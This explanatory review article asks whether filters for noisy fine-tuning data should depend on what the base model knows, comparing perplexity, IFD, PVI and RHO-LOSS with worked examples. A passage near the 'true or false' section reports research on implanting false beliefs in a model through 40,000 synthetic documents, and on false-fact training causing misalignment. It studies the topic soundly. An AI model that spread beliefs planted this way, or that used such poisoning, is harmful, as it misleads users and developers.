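# Does the right filter for noisy fine-tuning data depend on what the base model already knows?

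## What is noise in fine-tuning data, and how is it filtered?

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller datasets so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation or does better in a field such as medicine. These datasets are rarely clean. People make mistakes when they write examples, text taken from web pages includes clutter, and the language models that now write many of the examples get some answers wrong. Filtering means finding the material that does not help and removing it or reducing its influence on training. Researchers disagree about whether a filter can work from the text alone or has to take account of what the model already knows.

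### How a model learns from one response

The base model is the pretrained language model before the fine-tuning in question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains that model further to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Software first splits each response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The token probability, p, is the probability it assigns to the next token in the training response, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

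The standard training loss is the negative log likelihood (NLL), which is −log p for a token the model gives probability p, and the sum of those terms for a whole response (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Log Likelihood*). Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token. It equals 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. A perplexity of 4 means the model predicts the text about as well, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

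This example uses the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the response "It is Paris.", with invented probabilities but the real arithmetic.

| Token | Token probability p | NLL (−ln p) | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The response has a total negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 1.03, an average of 0.26 per token, and a perplexity of about 1.3. If "Lyon", with a probability of 0.01, replaces "Paris" and the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, that token has an NLL of 4.61, the total rises to 5.53, and the perplexity rises to about 4. More than four fifths of the loss then comes from the wrong word. The numbers would be the same if the unlikely token were correct but stated a fact the model had never seen.

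The last column of the table shows how strongly each token affects the model during training. The model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit and written z, then converts these scores to probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over the whole vocabulary. The NLL of the correct token y is therefore −z_y + log Σ e^(z_j), and its derivative with respect to z_y is −1 + p, where p is the probability of y. The gradient on the correct token's logit thus has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so it is 50 times smaller for the token the model already predicts.

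Training changes the logits only indirectly, though, by changing the model's parameters. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to the parameters, showing that the size of their gradient is at most 2L(1 − p), where L caps how fast any logit can change as the parameters change. This upper limit guarantees that a confidently predicted token contributes little, but not that an unlikely token contributes much.

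Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that easy tokens nonetheless take up most of the training and leave too little for the rare, hard ones. If the 1 − p weight is a fair guide, easy tokens can dominate only in total, because it takes fifty tokens at p = 0.99 to match one at p = 0.5. Ordinary prose does contain a great many easy tokens, so the argument could hold.

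### Five things called noise

The word "noise" covers at least five different faults in this literature, and they call for different remedies.

- A wrong answer, such as "It is Lyon."
- Garbled text: misspellings, broken grammar, stray web code.
- Irrelevant content, such as a recipe that opens with the cook's holiday memories.
- Content the model already produces. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gives the case of teaching a model that Paris is the capital of France, which it picked up in pretraining.
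- Content the model cannot learn from the examples given, such as the bare final answer to a hard problem, without the working, when the model cannot do the working itself.

Work on the last two is usually called *model-aware* selection. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) places them at opposite ends of one scale. An example the model can already reproduce gives little new signal, and one far beyond its ability may give mostly noise.

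A filter can detect garbled text from the text alone, and irrelevant text if it also has a description of the task. To detect a wrong answer such as "Lyon", it needs the right answer or a way to work it out. It doesn't need to consult the model being trained, because whether an answer is wrong doesn't depend on that model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AlpaGasus* that stronger models write eloquent wrong answers, which people find harder to catch. A filter cannot use the text alone to identify content that the model already produces or cannot learn, because the same sentence can be redundant for one model and new or out of reach for another.

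The faults also differ in how much damage they do. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares them directly on three small or older models, at corruption rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. The corruption either replaced the correct output with a wrong one or put typing or grammatical errors into the input. After clean training, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 was 94.4% accurate at telling positive from negative reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, its accuracy fell to 57.7%, which is close to chance. At the same rate, it was 94.2% with typing errors and 94.3% with grammatical errors. Wrong outputs did less damage in translation, where they lowered the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2's score by less than two points out of 52.

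However, the comparison put wrong answers in the outputs but spelling mistakes only in the inputs. When the loss covers only the response, the model is not trained to reproduce misspelled prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that messy prompts do little harm, but it doesn't show what messy responses would do.

### Filters that score the text without the model

A generic quality filter scores an example without using the model to be trained. A knowledge-relative filter, such as one that uses the base model's own perplexity, gives a score that depends on what the base model already knows or predicts. *MADS* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using the terms "data-aware" and "model-aware".

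*LIMA* (2023) gave generic filtering much of its early appeal. In it, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 curated examples, and people rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that a small, carefully chosen set of examples is enough to teach it how to respond.

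Later findings are mixed. *LIMI* (2025) extends the claim to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, with 78 examples outperforming datasets of several thousand. But in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that widely used models often train on hundreds of thousands to millions of examples. They found that many recent automatic selection methods did worse than random choice on pools of up to 5.8 million. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) had already reported that nearly all the methods it covered struggled to beat random choice significantly on pools of millions. A small curated set can work well, but this doesn't mean that an automatic filter can reliably find one.

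The simplest generic filters are rules. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lists common ones for web text: limits on average word length, on the share of very common words and on repetition. Zhou and colleagues filtered answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. They kept top answers with a score of at least 10, then removed any that were under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, were written in the first person or referred to other answers. They also fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model on 2,000 answers that had passed such rules and another copy on 2,000 unfiltered answers. ChatGPT graded both for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher.

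Rules can remove clutter but can't separate good explanations from dull ones, so researchers train models to rate quality. Wettig and colleagues built theirs for pretraining data, but the method isn't specific to it. They first showed the language model GPT-3.5-turbo pairs of texts and asked which had, for instance, more educational value. They then trained a smaller model to give each text a score s, so that the probability of preferring text B to text A is σ(s_B − s_A), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The smaller model could then score a corpus of 260 billion tokens, which would be impractical with the larger one.

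The researchers asked for pairwise comparisons because direct grades were less reliable. In a trial with ten documents, rankings from pairwise comparisons correlated at 0.79 with the researchers' own ranking, compared with 0.61 for rankings from grades out of ten. They found that using only the top-rated documents made models excel at some tasks but fall behind on others, and that mixing in lower-rated text gave steadier results.

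A third approach is to have a strong language model grade every example. Chen and colleagues did this with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples whose responses came from an OpenAI model. They had ChatGPT grade each response from 0 to 5 for accuracy and kept the 9,229 examples that scored 4.5 or more. Human judges preferred the model fine-tuned on this subset to one fine-tuned on all the data, giving the larger version of the subset model 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses over 160 prompts. However, it scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 46.1% against 47.9% for the model fine-tuned on all the data.

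Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, combined a grader with a trained rater in a system called DEITA. ChatGPT rewrote each of 2,000 seed examples several times, to make the instruction harder or the response better. It then ranked the versions side by side, because it tended to give most examples similar scores when it scored them one at a time. Two small models learned to predict the resulting scores for complexity and quality. DEITA then works down from the highest-scoring examples, skipping any too similar to those already chosen, until it has selected about 6,000.

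A separate test of the quality score used MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked out of 10. Selecting data by quality score instead of at random raised the result from 5.84 to 6.19 on a good pool and from 4.93 to 5.67 on a poor one. The larger gain on the poor pool is roughly what one would expect from a filter that removes bad text, since that pool contains more of it.

These graders may measure quality only superficially. Shen fine-tuned a model on just the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples that had received top grades from ChatGPT, and preferred Shen's model in 63% of comparisons and the other model in 20%. Language-model judges often favour long answers, which may explain part of the gap. Shen checked 50 verdicts from a related comparison by hand and found four in which the judge had preferred a worse answer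 because it was detailed.

Rules, raters and graders all give an example the same score regardless of which model will be trained on it. This is convenient and sometimes good enough, since Chen and colleagues saw gains from their filter with two generations of base model. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) argues that such methods apply broadly but do not reflect what a particular base model is missing.

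### What a filter does with its scores

A score changes nothing until it alters the training loss. Shen and colleagues write the possibilities as one formula, in which each token t has a weight w_t:

loss = −Σ w_t log p_t

Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. A filter can depart from that in three ways, and "It is Lyon." shows how they differ.

Dropping the example sets all its weights to 0, which removes the wrong word along with the rest of the response. This loses nothing useful when the answer is four tokens long, but it may lose a lot when the response is a long solution with one bad line.

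Token masking leaves chosen response tokens out of the loss but keeps them in the text the model reads. As Yang and colleagues describe, the developer replaces each masked token's label with a default value, often −100, which the training software skips. SFT commonly masks the prompt in the same way. Masking "Lyon" reduces the loss from 5.53 to 0.93, and the remaining loss comes from the other three tokens. The model is no longer trained to produce "Lyon" but still reads it when predicting the full stop. Masking "is" instead would change very little, because it contributed only 0.01 to the loss.

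Down-weighting keeps every token but gives some of them less influence. Li and colleagues test a loss of −p instead of −log p, which multiplies each token's gradient by its own probability. The size of the gradient on the correct logit changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For "Lyon", at p = 0.01, it drops from 0.99 to about 0.01, while for "It", at p = 0.5, it only halves. They also test a hard cut-off that ignores every token with p below 0.2, which is token masking with the base model's predictions as the score.

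The choice between a mask and a graded weight depends on how much one trusts the score. Shen and colleagues argue that graded weights have greater potential because they can preserve differences that a yes-or-no decision discards, but that they need a precise score and can amplify its errors. A mask is less sensitive to an imprecise score because a small error matters only for tokens near the threshold.

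## Why might the same example be noise for one model and signal for another?

The case for consulting the base model before filtering rests on a short argument.

1. Training changes a model only where its predictions differ from the data.
2. Where they differ, and by how much, depends on the model.
3. So the value of a training example depends on the model.

Yang and colleagues apply this to single tokens. They hold that the outcome of fine-tuning depends on the task and on what the base model already knows, so a search for noisy tokens has to consider both. They count a token as noise if it is unimportant to the model's reasoning, not new to the model, or irrelevant to the task. Under this definition, a correct and relevant token is noise if the base model already predicts it. They explain in their conference slides that a model need not learn common-sense knowledge repeatedly.

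*Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* states the conclusion directly for whole examples. *Data-DPO* (2026), which selects training data for models that read both images and text, likewise treats an example's fit with the model as separate from its quality.

The first premise follows from the 1 − p gradient, which almost vanishes for tokens the model predicts with confidence. But a model can "know" an answer at a probability well short of 1. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, that answer is always its top choice, but the gradient is still 0.4, so training on the example still changes the model. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), when Llama3-8B trained on questions it could already answer, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising, which left it overconfident. Whether known examples do harm overall can't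 be determined from the size of the gradient.

The word "where" in the first premise is also too strong, because the parameter changes driven by mismatched tokens alter other predictions too. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts that ranged from plain true statements to randomly ordered words. They trained a model on each text separately and tested it on unrelated sentences. After training on a text that linked the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

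The researchers compared several measurements taken before training, including text properties such as length and readability, as predictors of this spillover. The most consistent predictor was the probability the model gave to the keyword in its context. Spillover appeared when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above it. The same pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. This is good evidence that a model's own predictions carry information that the text alone does not. It is less direct evidence that the same text affects two models differently, since the main comparison was between texts within a single model.

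The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that an example's value lies in the change it causes. Even with that premise, the argument concerns the size of the change and not whether the change is good. The vermilion text, for example, had a large but bad effect. The argument is a reason to look at the base model's predictions, but it doesn't favour surprising examples over familiar ones. Developers who drop the tokens a model already predicts and developers who drop the tokens it gives a low probability could both accept it.

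### Information that a model can use

Information theory offers a more exact version of the idea. Its standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an intercepted, encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

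H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V achieves

H_V(Y|∅) = the same, with the input left blank

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The last line is the V-usable information, which measures how much the input improves the best prediction the reader can make. This quantity equals Shannon's measure if V contains every possible function. If V is limited, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information by Shannon's measure, but it makes the message usable to a reader who could not have broken the code. Similarly, setting out the steps of a solution can help a model that could not have worked them out.

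Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend the definition to single examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model, g′, on inputs with their labels, and another copy, g, on the labels with blank inputs. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an example, in bits, is

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Suppose a medical question has four options that are equally common as answers, so both models below give the right one a probability of 0.25 when the question is blank. The other probabilities are invented.

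| Model | Right answer, question blank | Right answer, question shown | PVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows some medicine | 0.25 | 0.80 | +1.68 bits |
| Knows none | 0.25 | 0.125 | −1.00 bits |

The question and label are the same in both rows, but one model gains 1.68 bits from reading the question, while the other predicts the label better without it. A negative score can also mean that the label is wrong. If the dataset marked a wrong option as correct, and the model with some medical knowledge gave that option a probability of 0.05, the example's PVI for that model would be −2.32 bits. Among the ten lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar test, Ethayarajh and colleagues found some that were difficult but correctly labelled and others that they judged to be mislabelled, such as "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical.

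PVI depends on the model by definition, but different models' scores can still agree closely. On a large set of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, scores from different models had correlations above 0.80. Scores from repeated runs of BERT had correlations above 0.85, so changing the model may have mattered little more than rerunning it. On the grammar test, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65, which the researchers attribute to noisier estimates because that dataset contains less usable information. The models were small and fairly similar, so a weak model and a strong one would probably disagree more than these did.

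PVI describes a model after fine-tuning, but a filter has to select data before fine-tuning, so PVI is not quite suited to filtering. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) comes closer by adapting the measure to models that are given examples in their prompt. PVI also measures how easy an example is, and the easiest examples may be the least useful for training a model.

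### One example and three models

Three hypothetical models might train on the question "What is the capital of the country where the Danube rises?" The first already answers it correctly, with Berlin. The second, if asked separately, answers that the Danube rises in Germany and that Germany's capital is Berlin, but it doesn't combine the two facts and usually answers Vienna. The third has learned neither fact.

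The dataset might contain only the answer, "Berlin", or an answer that includes the reasoning, "The Danube rises in Germany, whose capital is Berlin." The table gives invented probabilities for the key tokens.

| Token | Knows the answer | Has the ingredients | Has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Berlin" as the bare answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "Germany" in the worked answer | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
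| "Berlin" later in the worked answer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The model that knows the answer has little to learn from either version, except perhaps how to phrase a reply. The model with both facts but not the answer has an NLL of 3.00 on the bare answer, but a total of only 0.53 on the two key tokens of the worked answer. It can already nearly produce each step, so the example teaches it to take the steps in order, which might carry over to the same question about the Rhine. The model with neither fact has an NLL of 3.91 on the bare answer and 6.91 on the two tokens of the worked one. It could memorise the sentence, but this would be unlikely to help it with the Rhine.

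On the bare answer, then, the loss barely separates a model that is one step away from a model that knows nothing relevant. A high loss could also come from random characters. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* tries to define what the loss misses, with a quantity it calls the assimilation gap:

G(x, y) = ψ(K_y) − ψ(K_y∩)

Here K_y is the amount of storable content in the response y, and K_y∩ is the part the model can already retrieve from its weights when given the prompt x. The function ψ(K) = cK − φ(K) is the reduction in what the model must carry through its layers as it reads when K units of content are in its weights. The model then carries only a pointer, with load φ(K), instead of the content itself, which has a larger load of c per unit. The reduction is zero when K is zero and grows with K.

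The gap is zero when the model already retrieves everything in the response, so K_y∩ equals K_y. It is also zero when the response contains nothing to learn, as with random characters, because both terms are then zero. The loss, however, is very high on random characters.

The Danube example also shows a weakness in the gap as a measure. Let c be 1 and the pointer cost 0.2 per unit, so that ψ(K) = 0.8K, and count the worked answer as two units of content. The gap is 0 for the model that knows the answer, 0.8 for the model with the ingredients if the question leads it to retrieve one of the two facts, and 1.6 for the model with neither. The gap is therefore largest for the model least prepared to use the example, which fits poorly with the same paper's remark that an example far beyond a model's ability may be mostly noise. Unless "storable" means storable by this model from this example,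 the gap accounts for redundant text and gibberish but not for content beyond the model's ability.

The gap is a theoretical quantity derived from a simplified account of how much each layer can carry. The researchers say the theory predicts the direction of effects but not their size. In practice, they estimate the gap with a score called CAP, which compares the model's internal state on the dataset's response with its state on one the model generated.

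### True or false, known or unknown

Training on a false answer may harm some models more than others, even though the answer is false for all of them. The table separates four cases by whether the dataset's answer is true and whether the model knows the true answer. A model "knows" the true answer if it can produce it when asked, even when the dataset gives a false one.

| | Base model knows the true answer | Base model does not know it |
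|---|---|---|
| Dataset's answer is true | Low loss. The example adds little content but can teach format. | High loss. The example adds content, which is useful if the developer wants new knowledge in the model. |
| Dataset's answer is false | High loss. The example works against stored knowledge, which may resist it or suffer damage. | Usually high loss. The model has no stored fact to set against the answer, so it may learn it like a true one. |

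If the argument is right, a score based on the model's own predictions should be good at finding true answers the model already knows but poor at telling the other three cases apart, because all three tend to produce a high loss.

For true answers, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) draws the same distinction as the top row. It asks the base model each question several times, with different examples in the prompt, and labels a fact unknown if the model never gets it right. It then uses accuracy on the known training facts as a measure of how well the model has learned the task format, and accuracy on the unknown ones as a measure of new factual learning.

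*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about false answers. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the claim, mixed with ordinary web text. The model adopted plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. It used them in related tasks and defended them when challenged. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up much less well under scrutiny. This fits the bottom row of the table, though 40,000 supporting documents give a model far more exposure to a claim than a stray wrong answer in a fine-tuning dataset.

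Training on a falsehood can make a model forget things it already knew, even if it doesn't learn the falsehood. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) trained GPT-2, a small, older model, on 10, 100 or 1,000 facts that conflicted with ones it had already learned. The more conflicting facts it was trained on, the more of its old knowledge it lost.

The table is too coarse in two places. A true answer may be unfamiliar because the model has nothing on the subject, or because it has a different answer stored, as when a country has changed its prime minister since pretraining. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that an update that contradicts the model's knowledge looks the same to the model as a false fact. The paper finds that training on facts the model knows to be false can cause misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. If true updates have the same effect,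 which experiments with false facts can't establish by themselves, then correct and necessary data could also cause misalignment.

The model can also make the same mistake as the dataset. If a misconception is common on the web, the base model may already repeat it, in which case a dataset that repeats it will have a low loss. Only a check against an outside source of truth would catch the error.

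### The aim of the training

Whether unfamiliar content is noise also depends on what the developer wants. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its new drug protocol, the tokens that the base model could not have predicted, such as the doses, are the reason for the training. A company that only wants clearer summaries of medical notes might regard those same tokens as a distraction.

Much of the evidence in favour of familiar data concerns aims like the company's. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) summarises earlier findings that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, works best when the data agrees with what the model already knows. The same work found that adding inconsistent knowledge can make the model worse. These are reasons not to use instruction tuning to add facts if there is another way to supply them, but they don't help the hospital decide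 which lines of its protocol to leave out. Two developers with the same base model and dataset could reasonably want opposite filters, so the conclusion should be that an example's value depends on the model and the aim together.

A model's general strength is easier to look up than its knowledge of a topic, but it is an imperfect substitute. The two often go together, yet even a very strong model knows nothing about a protocol that the hospital wrote last week. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared training on long worked solutions, or on solutions written by a large model, with training on simpler alternatives. The long and large-model solutions helped some models but hurt small ones. However, models specialised in mathematics usually had less trouble than general ones, and the researchers suggest that small models struggle partly because they know too little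 about the subject.

### Knowledge that is stored but hard to reach

So far, we have said that a model knows something if it can produce it when asked. Researchers increasingly distinguish this accessible knowledge from latent knowledge, which the model has stored but may fail to retrieve. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* describes pretraining as mainly expanding latent knowledge and fine-tuning as mainly expanding accessible knowledge.

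In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared how much knowledge they could detect from a model's internal state and from its output probabilities. They tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. For each question, they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model and checked how often a given score ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Some scores used only the probabilities the model assigns to text, while another came from a simple classifier trained to read the model's internal state. The classifier revealed more knowledge in all three models, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the right answer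 in 1,000 attempts.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Their test needs only a model's outputs, so they could include leading commercial models. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the fact when given the passage leading up to it. It *knows* the fact only if it can answer four questions about it, two in each direction, each correctly more than half the time. A model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

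GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without thinking (writing out intermediate steps first). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that missing facts should be addressed by changing pretraining, and failures of recall by changing post-training.

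The concept of usable information also applies here. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a model's internal state can contain a lot of information about an answer in a form so convoluted that a given predictor can use very little of it. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier is in effect a predictor that can use some of the information the model doesn't use in its own output.

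A wrong answer from the base model is therefore ambiguous. The model may lack the fact, in which case the example adds knowledge, or it may have stored the fact and need only practice in retrieving it. A filter that discards every question the model gets wrong removes both kinds of example, including the second kind, which would suit a developer who wants to draw out existing ability. The balance between the two varies with the material. Wikipedia is common in pretraining data, so the 95–98% figure would not carry over to private or recent documents, where an unknown fact probably is missing. For widely published facts, asking once in a single wording is likely to overstate what a model lacks. Rephrasing the question, reversing it or letting the model think first would give a more accurate estimate, but the developer would have to run the model several times on every example.

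## How do filters that consult the base model score whole examples?

A filter that consults the base model has to use it to give each example a single score. Researchers have proposed several scores, and they disagree about whether to keep the examples with high scores or low ones. Four invented answers to the question "Why does ice float on water?" show how much the choice matters.

The table gives each answer's average NLL per token under three conditions. The first uses the base model with the question as context, and the second uses the base model without the question. The third uses a reference model, trained on a small set of good explanations, with the question as context.

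| Answer | Type | Base model, with question | Base model, no question | Reference model, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ice floats because it is less dense than water." | Familiar | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| "Freezing locks water molecules into an open lattice that takes up more room." | Learnable | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| "Ice flts bcz td td dens lattce watr" | Garbled | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| "Ice floats because it is colder than the water below." | Wrong | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

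The base model would already write something like the familiar answer. The learnable answer contains facts that the model has stored but does not usually output.

### Perplexity

A perplexity filter needs only one pass of the model over each example. When the model is given the question, the four answers have perplexities of 1.5 (familiar), 4.5 (learnable), 6.0 (wrong) and 365 (garbled). A developer who keeps the highest scores, expecting the model to learn most from surprising text, selects the garbled answer first and the wrong one second.

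Real data behaves similarly. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, found that the examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly those whose labels the researchers had corrupted. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, but Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, found the same tendency in SFT. They swapped 20% of the responses in a dataset for responses to other prompts, then kept the half of each training batch with the highest loss. Of the examples kept, 43.6% were corrupted. Without added corruption, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.8 over four tasks when trained with this rule, 52.6 when trained on a random half of each batch, and 54.2 when trained on the whole batch.

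Keeping the lowest-scoring examples avoids garbled text but fills the dataset with familiar answers. A compromise is to keep those with mid-range scores. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) does this when it picks examples for a short warm-up run, to avoid both trivial and noisy text.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) provide the largest body of evidence in favour of low perplexity in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments...*. They fine-tuned 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly seven billion parameters, using ten datasets of code, mathematics, general conversation and older language tasks. For many models and tests, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model gave larger gains. Perplexity predicted the gains better than either the average length of the training text or its similarity in topic to the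 test.

These comparisons are between whole datasets, though, which differ in more than perplexity. FLAN, a collection of older language tasks whose answers are often only a word or two, lowered most scores, while the conversational datasets Alpaca and UltraChat generally raised them. Training on such short answers may make a model worse at conversation, whatever their perplexity. The study supports choosing a dataset that has low perplexity under the base model. But even if low perplexity is the real cause, a pattern across ten datasets is much weaker evidence for keeping only the lowest-perplexity examples within one of them.

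### Instruction-following difficulty

A response can have a high perplexity because the text is unusual in itself or because the model can't see how it follows from the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to isolate the second cause with a score called instruction-following difficulty (IFD). Its usual form today, as in *CodeACT* (2024), is

IFD(x, y) = PPL(y|x) / PPL(y)

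where PPL(y|x) is the perplexity of the response after the prompt, and PPL(y) is its perplexity with no prompt. A low score means the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. A score of 1 or more means the prompt doesn't help at all, which suggests that the response belongs to some other prompt. The filter drops those examples and keeps the highest scores among the rest, typically the top 5% or 10%.

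Li, Zhang and colleagues originally divided the average losses rather than the perplexities. Both versions have the same cut-off at 1, but they can rank examples differently. The ratio of perplexities equals e raised to the power L(y|x) − L(y), where L is the average loss, so it depends only on the difference between the losses. If the prompt lowers the loss from 1.6 to 0.4 on one example and from 3.2 to 2.0 on another, both have an IFD of 0.30 under the perplexity version, but 0.25 and 0.63 under the loss version. The exponent in the perplexity version is closely related to the PVI formula for usable information, but its sign is reversed, it is averaged over tokens, and it uses the base model instead of two fine-tuned copies. IFD therefore selects examples whose prompts give the model very little usable information about the response, as long as they give it some.

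In the original procedure, the researchers sorted the prompts into 100 clusters, took ten examples from each, and trained the model on those 1,000 for one pass to give it some basic ability to follow instructions. That model then scored the whole dataset. In 100 comparisons by human judges, a LLaMA-7B model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the model trained on all of it 49 times, tied 25 times and lost 26 times. The result was much closer with the top 10% of another dataset, WizardLM, at 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses. The 5% Alpaca model scored lower on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with 36.5% against 41.7% for the full-data model. Models trained on the examples with the lowest IFD scores did worst of all the alternatives tested.

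The prompts at each end of the scale suggest why this might work. The top 5% contained many requests to write a story, generate a list or explain a concept, while the bottom 5% contained many requests to rewrite, edit or classify a sentence. A request to edit a sentence already contains most of the response, so the prompt would greatly help any competent model predict it, whereas a request for a story leaves many possible responses for any model. Although IFD is computed with the base model, much of what it measures here may be the type of task, which doesn't change from one model to another. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which weak and strong models gave consistent IFD scores.

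On the ice question, the familiar answer scores 0.30, the wrong one 0.45, the learnable one 0.55 and the garbled one 0.90. The garbled answer's misspelt words still relate to ice, so the question makes them slightly easier to predict. That answer therefore passes the cut-off and then ranks highest. Pure gibberish would score close to 1 and might fall on either side of the cut-off.

This weakness matters less when another check comes first. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) filters examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. It first removes code that fails a test of whether it works, then uses IFD to select from the rest. It drops examples that score 1 or above and doesn't favour the highest scores among those that remain.

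### Loss in excess of a reference model's

Mindermann and colleagues began with the goal and worked back to a score. They wanted the training example that would most reduce the model's loss on a held-out set of data. Training on every candidate in turn to find out would be far too expensive, but Bayes' rule gives a way round it. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far and H the held-out set. If p(H | …) stands for the probability of the held-out answers given their questions, then

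log p(H | D, (x, y)) = log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D) + log p(H | D)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate is the one with the largest value of

L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; D, H)

Reducible holdout loss (RHO-LOSS) approximates the current model's loss on an example minus the loss of a model that has also learned from a held-out set. The second model would need retraining after every step, so RHO-LOSS instead uses a model trained only on the held-out set. This substitute model can be small and fairly weak.

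The subtraction separates the learnable answer from the other three, which perplexity can't do. The learnable answer scores 0.8. The familiar answer about ice scores only 0.1, because the base model's loss on it was already low. The garbled answer scores 0, because training on good explanations doesn't help a model predict garbled text. The wrong answer scores −0.6, because a model trained on good explanations assigns it a lower probability than the base model does.

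The held-out set also defines the goal of the training. A hospital could use part of its new drug protocol as the held-out set, which should raise the scores of examples that teach the rest of the protocol. A company that wanted clearer summaries would use good summaries. In each case, someone has to supply a good held-out set, because errors in it lead to errors in the filter's scores.

On Clothing-1M, about a million web photographs with many wrong labels, RHO-LOSS reached the accuracy of ordinary training in one eighteenth of the steps and finished 2% higher. The gains for language models have been smaller. Chen, Luo and colleagues used RHO-LOSS to select half of each batch in SFT, with a larger model as the reference. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.7, compared with 52.6 when trained on a random half of each batch and 54.2 on the whole batch. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.0, compared with 66.8 and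 68.5. RHO-LOSS therefore did better than random selection but worse than training on all the data. One explanation is that the SFT datasets, which were used as published, contained much less noise than Clothing-1M.

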